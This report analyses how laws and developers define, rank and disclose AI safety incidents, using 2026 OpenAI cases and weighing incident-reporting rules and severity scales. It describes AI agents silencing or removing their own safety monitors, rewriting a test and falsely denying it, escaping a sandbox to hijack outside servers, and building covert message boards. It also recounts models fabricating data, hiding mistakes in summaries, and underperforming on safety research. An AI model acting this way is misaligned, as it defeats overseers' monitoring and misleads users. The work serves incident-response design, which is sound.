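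1. **Detection.** Possible incidents come to light through automated monitoring, reports from employees or users, contact from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform.
2. **Triage.** Staff follow the plan's procedures to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams.
3. **Investigation and containment.** Response teams establish the root cause, scope and impact, and act to limit the damage if necessary.
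4. **Longer-term fixes.** After the investigation, OpenAI addresses the root causes. It may also hold a retrospective "if needed".
5. **External reporting.** OpenAI checks the incident against its legal duties and voluntary commitments. If the incident is reportable, staff gather the information and send it to the authorities by the deadline.

OpenAI says the internal plan has a broad scope and definitions suited to operational decisions. The legal definitions are used only at the end, which seems right because an on-call engineer should not have to interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" before stopping a run.

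But OpenAI does not publish the broad definition. Section 2.6 also leaves out the severity levels, the time allowed for each step, who makes the decisions, and which of the two plans applies when the intruder is OpenAI's own model. The internal documents may settle these points, but OpenAI has not shown that staff followed them in May and June. The two warnings came through employees and automated monitoring, both on OpenAI's list of detection channels, so the trouble began at triage.

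The vagueness also makes enforcement harder. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a company can hardly break a commitment to hold a retrospective "if needed". California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each listed subject, while New York's act will require somewhat more, a description "in detail" of how they handle it.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. If they do, each has the same duty to publish a passage on how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The law does not require them to adopt OpenAI's steps or to release the internal plan behind the passage.

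### The July intrusion under each definition

The published accounts of the intrusion do not mention any deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

| Definition and element | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to weights causing injury | Not met | The known thefts were of credentials and code, and nobody was reported hurt |
| SB 53: catastrophic harm | Not met | A cyberattack without meaningful oversight is the right kind of conduct, but the harm was too small |
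| SB 53: loss of control causing injury | Not met | OpenAI arguably lost control, but without injury |
| SB 53: deceptive techniques against the developer | Arguable | The agents made unauthorised accounts, but may not have meant to mislead anyone |
| SB 53: subverting controls or monitoring | Met | The agents got around OpenAI's network restrictions |
| SB 53: outside a test designed to elicit this | Probably met | The test measured hacking ability, not deception of OpenAI |
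| SB 53: materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | The attack showed new abilities, but the act sets no baseline |
| RAISE Act: all elements | As for SB 53 | The act was not yet in effect |
| EU Act: death, health or critical infrastructure | Not met | No report of any of these harms |
| EU Act: fundamental rights | Arguable | It depends on whether the agents exposed personal data |
| EU Act: serious harm to property | Arguable | It depends on the cost and on what counts as property |
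| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Met | The agents gained administrator control of another company's servers |
| OECD: incident | Met | Financial harm to an organisation is enough |
| OECD: serious incident | Arguable | Each jurisdiction may judge seriousness differently |

Whether the event counts as a safety incident in California therefore depends on the deception clause. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through technical barriers without deceiving anyone. The state could answer that creating an unauthorised administrator account to preserve access is a way of passing as a legitimate user. Both readings are plausible, and better evidence of what the agents were trying to hide would help decide between them.

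OpenAI might also claim the evaluation exception because the agents were taking a hacking test, but that argument is weaker. The testers wanted the agents to attack the test's targets, which did not include OpenAI's own controls. The exception would not apply to the agents that left notes on the message board in mid-May, because they were in training. But a few requests for missing files hardly demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

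The EU code looks simpler, because an intrusion of this kind easily fits the words "serious cybersecurity breach". But it is unclear whether such a breach counts without one of the Act's four outcomes, or whether the rules cover the internal research model that led the attack. Commitment 9 of the code covers the "entire model lifecycle", but much of the code concerns models that companies place on the EU market. OpenAI's framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

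The laws also set different reporting deadlines. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. If the event was reportable, the EU report was due by 25 July and the Californian one by 4 August. New York's deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in effect. OpenAI publicly announced its models' involvement on 21 July, before all these deadlines, but that does not replace a report to the authorities.

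If the count began on 5 July instead, when staff found that someone had taken over the internal service, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face started. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so only New York's would have come early enough to help. However, a state office might not have acted in those three days, and it is doubtful that the events known on 5 July met any of the four clauses.

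### Narrow or broad definitions

One argument for defining safety incidents by harm is that harm is easier to establish. Outsiders can usually determine whether someone died, while lawyers could dispute for months whether an agent used "deceptive techniques". Another is that this definition would produce fewer reports. A state office that received a separate report on each of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September 2026 would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

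Supporters of broader definitions can partly answer both points. Harm-based tests also use vague terms, such as "materially contribute" and "serious". As for volume, the EU code already lets companies cover several similar incidents in one report and supply near-miss data in aggregate.

If a company risks a fine for each event it fails to report, a wide definition may also discourage staff from looking closely or writing down what they find. Confidentiality helps, and California and New York both exempt incident reports from public disclosure. The European Commission has also said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

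The main argument for a broad definition is that waiting for harm delays reporting too long. More than six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the first compromise of Hugging Face's systems. In that time nobody was hurt and the known damage was inside OpenAI, so a law based purely on harm would probably not have required a report. Evidence can also disappear during the wait. According to act legal, the Commission reasons that the early signs of a serious incident are scattered and easily lost or overwritten before a company learns of it, so companies must keep records from the start.

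In the GitHub case, Mythos 5 invented people to vouch for harmful code. This caused no injury, so California's harm clauses do not apply. The deception clause does not apply either, because the model deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic. The event is a hazard under the OECD's scheme and at most a near miss under the EU's. Other developers would surely want to know that a model is willing to fabricate identities, yet none of these texts would have required anyone to file a separate report on it.

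A report is useful only if someone can interpret it. OpenAI's own staff, with full access to the systems, did not grasp the importance of the message board in May, and a regulator reading a short summary would probably have done no better. A regulator's one advantage is that it could notice the same behaviour at several companies. Regulators can draw on experience from other industries, and Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical ones for lessons on designing AI incident reporting, but AI itself has provided little experience so far. California's first public summary is not due until 2027 and will cover only the narrow category.

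A company can use one definition of an incident for its own staff and another for the authorities, so the two sides are less opposed than they seem. A broad internal definition, urgent reports of serious harm, and regular aggregate data on near misses would answer most of the objections on both sides. On paper, OpenAI's framework has the broad definition and the urgent reports. The EU code has urgent reports and a limited form of the aggregate data. A broad internal definition would have covered the message board in late May if the team that saw it had known the definition applied to them.

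## How do developers rank severity?

A broad definition of an incident gives staff more events to sort. People use the word "severity" for three different rankings: how much harm has occurred, how urgently staff must act, and how soon the public is told. An event can rank high on one and low on another. For example, an agent that has just switched off its own monitor may need attention within minutes even if it has harmed nobody. A leak that is already over may have done great harm, with nothing left for staff to stop.

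Staff have to decide how fast to react to an event, usually before they know how harmful it is. If they wait to find out, they'll react slowly to anything unfamiliar.

A fourth ranking can add to the confusion. The "risk tiers" in OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 rank models from 1 to 3 by what they can do. In the loss-of-control category, for example, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. A model in any tier can have a trivial or a serious incident.

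### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

OpenAI has described its disclosure ranking in more detail than the other two developers, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It published the framework on 16 September 2026 with six reports on model behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Until then, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had often either held cases until it could report several together or included them in the documents it publishes with new models.

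OpenAI promised the disclosure framework when it confirmed that its agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident did not fit cleanly under the categories of security breaches and serious harm in the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

Any employee may flag a suspected case. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives OpenAI's test for what counts, which is behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether the event affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. They place the case on one of three tracks:

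- **Ready for disclosure.** The case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- **Minor investigation.** The case needs more technical review first, and the target is 12 business days.
- **Large investigation.** The case is complex and may involve notifying a third party or a wider safety review. OpenAI has set no deadline.

A published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. OpenAI can publish before it has fixed the problem. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI may also issue a first notice while it is still investigating, though security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

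These tracks rank cases by how much work remains before publication, which is only loosely related to how bad they are. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the large-investigation track. The most serious case so far would therefore have had no deadline, while a case of a model inventing a citation might be published within about a week. A deadline for the first notice alone would not put victims at risk, even though they may need time for repairs. In July, OpenAI announced its models' involvement the day after it linked them to the intrusion.

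OpenAI appears to have met its own target at least once. On 20 October it disclosed that two coding agents had weakened its internal monitoring, one on 3 October and the other on 6 October. The disclosure came twelve weekdays after the first event and ten after the second, which would fit the minor-investigation track even if the count began with the events.

Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six cases reported in September to October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. If OpenAI observed all six within the last six months, as it writes, it must have noticed that one months after it happened. A target that runs from the day an employee flags a case would not have shortened that delay.

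The main objection to the framework is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. An employee can ask for publication, but technical staff decide. Fried and Sabin explain that an overruled employee can appeal to OpenAI's senior leadership. However, The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki case for weeks and said nothing. If that is right, an appeal to them would probably have changed little.

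Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework has explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI says it leans towards publishing when it is unsure how significant an incident is. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The article says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

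For now, outsiders can check how long OpenAI took to publish a case, but not whether it left a case out.

### Escalation triggers and training thresholds

Urgency is the most important ranking during an incident, but OpenAI has published much less about it. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said it was developing "severity-based escalation triggers" for its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. These would cover behaviour such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting around another company's security controls. The finished scheme would state which behaviours staff must escalate and what response goes with each severity level.

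All three examples come from the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI did not present the list as complete. An agent that switches off its own monitor two months later doesn't clearly fall under any of them, unless OpenAI counts a monitor as a boundary.

OpenAI had some more definite rules on urgency. It connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

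The new rule reverses the burden of proof by making doubt a reason to pause. On 27 June, the on-call staff linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation and let the evaluation continue. The same mistake is still possible under the new rule because "false positive" is ambiguous. The June alert was accurate, since agents were sweeping the network, but a responder could still call it false because a hacking test explained the activity. The 30-minute limit helps only if staff have to show that the activity was authorised, not just where it came from.

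Training needs its own thresholds, because misbehaviour there can become part of the model. The model that led the July intrusion, for instance, had trained while the first message board was open. OpenAI says it will set severity thresholds for three responses during reinforcement learning:

| Response | What it would probably mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Immediate containment | Staff stop the run or cut it off from other systems at once |
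| Mitigation during training | The run continues while staff change the tasks, the scoring or the monitoring |
| Mitigation before the next run | The run finishes, and staff fix the problem before starting another |

OpenAI named the responses but not the behaviour that would lead to each, so the right-hand column is an interpretation. Mitigation before the next run is the riskiest category to get wrong. A model that is rewarded for a bad habit for the rest of a run may finish with the habit well established, and later models may inherit it if OpenAI uses that model as their starting point or teacher.

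OpenAI has revealed its top severity tier but does not appear to have published the full set since August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the highest level is called P0 and that only a P0 rating pages the security team immediately. It is unclear how many levels lie below P0 and what puts an event in each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes four layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. Those reviews determine what a model may do next, not how severe a past event was.

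Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a severity rating followed a rule or someone's judgement. They also cannot compare ratings between companies, because one developer may put an incident in its top tier that another would put in its second.

### How outside researchers score harm

Researchers outside the companies mostly rank incidents by harm, because that is what they can see. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts alleged harms as well as confirmed ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository provides categories of harm and severity scales. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws on both to test whether reporting triggers catch the incidents they are meant to catch. It uses the MIT categories and a numbered scale on which Level 4 is "severe" and Level 5 is "catastrophic".

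They first built a set of eight criteria from AI laws and from practice in public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the event outside the scheme's scope, as military uses may be?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, with or without confirmed harm.
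4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached Level 4 or 5?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems share?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". The scheme is for deciding when governments should coordinate across borders, so "discard" doesn't mean a developer should ignore the event.

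Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented cases, nine of which have entries in the AI Incident Database. For each case, they asked whether the scheme would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. They rated five cases "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard".

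The scheme worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked less well for harm that builds up. For example, users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, but any single image might score only 2 or 3. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This was even harder to score because no single event marks its beginning or end.

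Part of the problem was that the scale has no way to combine scores from different categories. Gomez and colleagues scored both cases at Level 3 in several categories and at Level 4 in none, yet they list both as "escalate" on the grounds that the combined harm was severe enough. That may well be right, but the decision seems to rest more on their judgement than on the scale. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and that ten cases cannot represent every kind of risk.

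From the exercise, they identify four design faults in existing rules, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act:

- Most triggers need confirmed harm, even for dangers where acting after the harm is too late.
- The rules assess each incident alone and miss harm that accumulates.
- Some thresholds make sense to lawyers, but staff cannot test them against the data they have. An infringement of fundamental rights is one example.
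- The rules look for separate events and overlook conditions that go on all the time.

Financial regulation shows that workable thresholds are possible. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance set numerical thresholds, including more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption and a loss above €100,000. An on-call engineer could check these in minutes. AI behaviour is harder to count, but whether an agent wrote to a system outside its sandbox is a comparable yes-or-no test.

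Gomez and colleagues also argue that better triggers are not enough, because triggers depend on agreed definitions, and those definitions depend on someone collecting data. The late-May sighting of the message board fits this argument, because nobody is known to have classified it.

### Three events on three rankings

The table applies the three rankings to the alert of 27 June, a model's upload of a file to a public website in October 2025 so that it could cite the file, and the removal of a monitor on 6 October 2026. OpenAI supplied the "below P0" rating and the track for the Hugging Face case. The other placements are judgements based on the published facts.

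| Event | Harm that occurred | Urgency | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | Limited and internal: agents had taken over an OpenAI service, though responders had not yet found this out | High under the August rules, since agents were coordinating and crossing boundaries; at the time, staff advised against a stop | Public on 26 August as part of the Hugging Face case, which belongs on the track with no deadline |
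| Unrequested file upload | None reported | Low, unless the file was confidential | Public about 11 months later; simple enough for the six-day track |
| Removal of a monitor | None reported | Below P0, so no immediate page to security; arguably too low | Public after ten weekdays, which fits the 12-day track |

The upload and the monitor removal rank equally on harm, although few safety teams would want to treat them the same way. The disclosure ranking nearly reverses the order an outsider might expect, with the simplest case due first and the most dangerous one last. Only the urgency ranking separates the June alert from the upload as later events would justify, and OpenAI has published the fewest criteria for that ranking.

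Potential harm accounts for much of the difference. Responders on 27 June saw little damage, but they saw agents trained to hack moving through a shared network. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar case at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored 2 or 3, but misuse of the tokens could have raised the score to 4 or 5.

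Ranking severity by what could have happened is difficult because almost any event could have been worse. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs only when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting damage. The June alert met the first condition, with 14 days left before the intrusion. It also met the third, since OpenAI could see its agents and Hugging Face could see the break-in, but neither could see both. The second is debatable, because a responder on 27 June could reasonably have judged that severe harm was not likely. A simple rule about boundaries would therefore have been more useful that day than an estimate of probability.

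Deception increases urgency for a different reason: it makes the remaining evidence less reliable. The agent that removed the monitor told its user it had not done so. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, calls the claim incorrect, and OpenAI does not yet know whether its models tend to avoid oversight. Responders don't need to settle that before they act. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because staff can rarely establish it during triage. Whether the agent lied or was mistaken, the user could no longer rely on its account, and someone had to check the system directly.

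A trigger for false statements would still be too narrow. In the 3 October case, the agent suppressed safety alerts and then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. Help Net Security does not suggest this was untrue. A better trigger would cover any unauthorised change that stops people learning what an agent is doing, whatever it says afterwards.

Events that look minor on their own can rank as more severe when they recur. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). That many cases point to a fault in how OpenAI enforces monitoring rather than a one-off slip, and the company now accepts that there was a gap. The same reasoning applies to the message board, which OpenAI staff noticed in May and again in June. Staff can rank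 by recurrence only if they record minor cases where the next responder will look.

Outsiders can hardly judge how often incidents recur. OpenAI cautions that its reports describe individual instances and do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. One report gives a count of 27 task summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, but readers cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many summaries OpenAI examined.

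Some behaviour, such as reward hacking in training, is too common to escalate case by case. For harms that occur continually, Gomez and colleagues propose a method used by banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Their proposal concerns harm to users, but a developer could apply it to reward hacking by measuring the normal rate and escalating when the rate jumps or a new form appears. They caution that a reliable baseline requires a large number of consistently labelled events. A developer would therefore have to start labelling low-ranking cases well before it needed the baseline.

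## Why do security-breach tiers fail when no weakness was exploited?

Security teams built most severity tiers for break-ins, long before AI developers needed them. These tiers measure damage to three properties of a system: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody changes data or software without permission) and availability (the system works when people need it). Assessors usually also consider what kind of data the attacker reached, who the attacker is and how much work recovery will take.

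Those questions have useful answers when someone has broken in, but they work badly when a model misuses access its developer gave it. Some then have no answer, and the answer to the rest tends to be "none". As a result, the event can be rated near the bottom of the scale, at a level where nobody is called.

Some scales would not register a model that hides its mistakes from its developer. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, for example, ranks events by total loss and by how many organisations suffered a financial impact of £1,000 or more (IT Brew, 2025), and such a model might not cost anyone that much for months.

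### The US scoring system

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a more detailed system, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), to decide which incidents matter most to the country. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, a federal agency that reports an incident receives a risk rating within an hour.

Assessors choose one response in each of eight categories. Every response has a score and every category has a weight. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that assessors multiply each response's score by the weight of its category and add up the results, which gives a weighted mean between 0 and 100:

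score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Here w is a category's weight and s is the score of the chosen response. The total determines which of six priority levels, from baseline to emergency, the incident receives. That level affects how urgently CISA acts and whether it involves senior leaders.

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, the official example, uses illustrative values that differ from the government's own, and organisations are meant to substitute values that suit them. The example below uses NCISS to score the message board that OpenAI's agents built in Artifactory, as it stood in mid-May 2026. The categories have equal weights, so each can add at most 12.5 points, and the response scores are also illustrative.

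| Category | What assessors judge | Message board in mid-May | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Effect on the organisation's services | None, since Artifactory kept working | 0 |
| Information impact | Data exposed, altered or lost | None reported | 0 |
| Recoverability | Time and resources needed to recover | Staff could delete the notes; no response covers a model that learned from them | 0 |
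| Location of observed activity | How sensitive that part of the network is | A shared internal service, though one the agents were supposed to use | 40 |
| Cross-sector dependency | How far other industries rely on the affected system | Not at all | 0 |
| Observed activity | What the attacker has done so far | No sensible value: the agents wrote notes with a credential OpenAI had given them | Blank |
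| Actor characterization | Who the attacker is | No sensible value: the actors were OpenAI's own models | Blank |
| Potential impact | What harm could follow | No sound basis for an estimate in May | Blank |

With three categories blank, the board scores 40 × 0.125, or 5 out of 100. US-CERT warns that the demo counts an unselected response as 0 and that the total is not accurate until the user has filled in every category. An assessor who entered the maximum in all three would get 42.5, and one who excluded them and rescaled the other five would get 8. The facts are the same each time, so the scores differ only because of how the assessor handles questions that don't apply.

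Averaging can also keep the score low when the potential impact is severe. If an assessor in May had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and given potential impact the full 100, the board would have scored only 17.5 with the other two categories still blank. A company could give potential impact a larger weight, but that would also raise the scores of all other events with an alarming worst case.

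The July intrusion is much easier to score from Hugging Face's side, because the company had lost data and control of its servers and had to recover. Even the actor can be recorded, since "unknown" is a common entry early in a breach.

NCISS ranks incidents by national importance, and a few notes on one company's server were not nationally important. But a developer that uses the same categories for its own tiers will have the same gaps.

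### Cases without an exploited weakness

The German wiki case shows how the same behaviour can be treated very differently depending on the damage. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), or about 18,000 according to The Next Web. Four of the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history.

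Neither article mentions a software flaw, a stolen password or a loss of data. Wikis are generally meant for visitors to write on, so the episode would probably have rated little worse than spam on a breach scale. The Next Web reports that OpenAI treated it as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and contrasts this with the traditional security response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Yet in both cases agents had set up a message board that nobody had authorised. The cases differed mainly in the harm to a third party, which is a poor guide to what the agents might do next.

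OpenAI's six reports of 16 September 2026 contain more examples. The descriptions in the table follow ITPro, and the right-hand column is a judgement based on those descriptions.

| What the model did | Exploited weakness | What a breach tier could count |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, so as to disregard its normal constraints | None reported | Nothing |
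| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, altered summaries to cover up mistakes or misaligned behaviour | None reported | Nothing |
| A model asked for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, and then invented the figures | Exposed keys | The unauthorised access, but not the invention |
| A model uploaded a file to the web so that it could cite it as a source | None reported | A leak, if the file was confidential |
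| Models used a software repository as a message board | None reported | Nothing, unless they disrupted the repository |
| Agents shared files through a public hosting site, though the task required local files only | None reported | A leak, if the files were confidential |

Only the access-key case clearly involved an exploited weakness, and a breach tier would cover the keys but not the fabricated figures. The owners could cancel the keys and close the incident without anyone rating the severity of the fabrication, which was worse for a user who relied on the figures. The altered summaries would get the lowest rating of all, although they damage the record that a supervisor or investigator would read.

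In October 2026, two OpenAI agents weakened their own safety monitoring. OpenAI described both cases on its Alignment Research Blog, according to the Engadget article *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything there. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, the trouble began 82 messages later, while the agent was repairing the software that ran the tasks. The misalignment monitor in that software had stalled. According to Help Net Security, the agent first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the work agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and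 had the subagent empty the lists of people who receive alerts and prevent any result from being saved unless alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but no alert reached a person.

On 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. The reference version had no monitor. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, but Astra softened this to "as appropriate" when it passed the job to a subagent. Both then read the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked, Astra replied that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

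Help Net Security and SMARTmania report that OpenAI did not rate either case P0, its top tier, and that no automatic system stopped either run. Neither names the tier OpenAI assigned. Business Today writes that OpenAI classified the incident as "highly critical", but this is probably a mistake, since The News International also says the events were not in the most critical tier.

A breach scale would give this incident a low rating. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI described an internal incident and listed no affected outside parties. But a finding of no harm is less reliable than usual when an agent has interfered with the monitoring. On 3 October staff could still check the monitor's records. A program that ran without a monitor would have left no such record, so an assessor should enter "unknown" for its effects.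 A scoring tool that counts blanks as zero would score those unknown effects as if there were none.

### No flaw, no loss, no intruder

After a breach, responders usually have something to patch. In mid-May, OpenAI had nothing to patch because the shared credential worked as intended. In July, OpenAI did fix flaws in Artifactory, but the agents soon had a new message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, they now wrote messages in folder names instead of in files. Agents could leave messages in almost any shared service that lets them create and name things, so closing one route leaves many others open.

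Security teams also share information by referring to known flaws. Many flaws receive a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same problem. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers to flaws in its products that outsiders report and that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It does not assign them to misconfigurations or model behaviour, and it directs people who report model behaviour to other channels.

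That is a reasonable limit for a catalogue of software flaws, and the policy does not cover what OpenAI's own staff find. But the exclusion leaves out agents' behavior, as the July case shows. One of the Artifactory flaws that agents exploited has a CVE number, but their practice of building message boards has no equivalent. A responder who came across the practice in June therefore had no standard entry under which to look for the May sighting.

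The rank also doesn't rise without a measurable loss, because a breach counts as more severe when the attacker takes more data or disables more systems. The message board's score would have stayed near zero as more agents joined, until they used it to reach the internet.

There was also no intruder to remove. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that models had set up. This was sensible, but an evaluation keeps launching new agents. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model had regained administrator access using key material and code they found in Artifactory, where earlier agents had left them. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need a permanent foothold because they could generate new credentials at any time.

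### A cause that copies and successors may share

Breach scales count affected machines or organisations, but when the cause lies in a model, the count may need to include every copy of it. The models in both October cases were already available to the public, according to Engadget, so customers could be running agents with the same tendency. Few customers give an agent the chance to edit OpenAI's monitoring, but many have their own controls that an agent might alter. An assessor who ranks only the run under investigation will miss the risk to other users.

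Security teams face a similar problem when a flaw in widely used software affects many organisations at once, and they rank the flaw accordingly. But the software's maker can usually identify the affected versions and send out a patch. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the October behaviour, which makes it hard to say which models are affected or what a patch would change.

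Later models may also share the cause, which is presumably why OpenAI stopped the models derived from the one that led the July intrusion and moved that model family's checkpoints into restricted storage. Neither step would follow from a breach score, which has no entry for derived models.

A new model can also develop a problem that its predecessor did not have. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the commentator thezvi quotes an OpenAI report that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles during safety research. In a coding evaluation, Astra completed about 10% of hidden scoring items when OpenAI presented the tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this gap. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

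A security-breach tier has almost nothing to measure when no weakness was exploited. Astra took no data and did not break into anything, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag most of the sessions. There was no event to score. But if a company relies on the model for safety research, slower or worse results could affect every later system that depends on that research.

Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that frameworks such as NIST's SP 800-61 do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that cannot tell how far a problem extends may also overreact by suspending a whole system unnecessarily. A severity scheme therefore needs some measure of spread, even a rough one, such as whether staff have seen the behaviour in one run, several runs of one model, or several models.

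### The case for keeping breach tiers

A company that replaced its breach tiers would lose a method that works for many incidents. Security tools raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, and responders recognised a problem, deleted the accounts and replaced the credentials without needing to know why the models had acted as they did. Many of the worst incidents also involved real weaknesses. In its summary of the Hugging Face case, OpenAI lists both unauthorised communication and exploited vulnerabilities as misaligned actions.

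Outsiders also have reason to want those tiers, because an organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs to know what it lost and how to recover, whatever the agent was trying to do. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. His firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and he compiled his higher count of more than 80 cases himself.

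The tiers still don't work as the only ranking, because staff misjudged how serious the June alert was. Both alerts also came only once agents were behaving like attackers, and OpenAI reports no alerts for the quieter activity in May.

A better defence of breach tiers is that companies can adapt them to cover oversight. An unauthorised change to a monitor is a loss of integrity, and an alert that reaches nobody is a loss of availability. On this view, the October cases involved security damage, and the only mistake was leaving monitoring off the list of critical systems. The enforcement gap that OpenAI has acknowledged could even count as a weakness.

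This argument is partly right, and adding monitoring to the list would be an easy improvement. But "weakness" stops being a useful term if it means only that an agent was able to do something it shouldn't, since any programmer with permission to edit the code could have removed the monitor. Averaging would also dilute the effect of the change on an NCISS score. With equal weights, raising functional impact from 0 to 100 adds only 12.5 points. A fixed minimum would work better. Any unauthorised loss of monitoring would start at a high tier, which staff could lower after checking what happened while monitoring was off.

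### How far does the insider comparison hold?

Security teams also prepare for employees who misuse access that their employer gave them. They typically give people only the access their jobs require, log what they do and stop them from approving their own work. NIST's 2012 guide had an "improper usage" category for such misuse. An agent that goes beyond its task could be treated as another untrustworthy insider.

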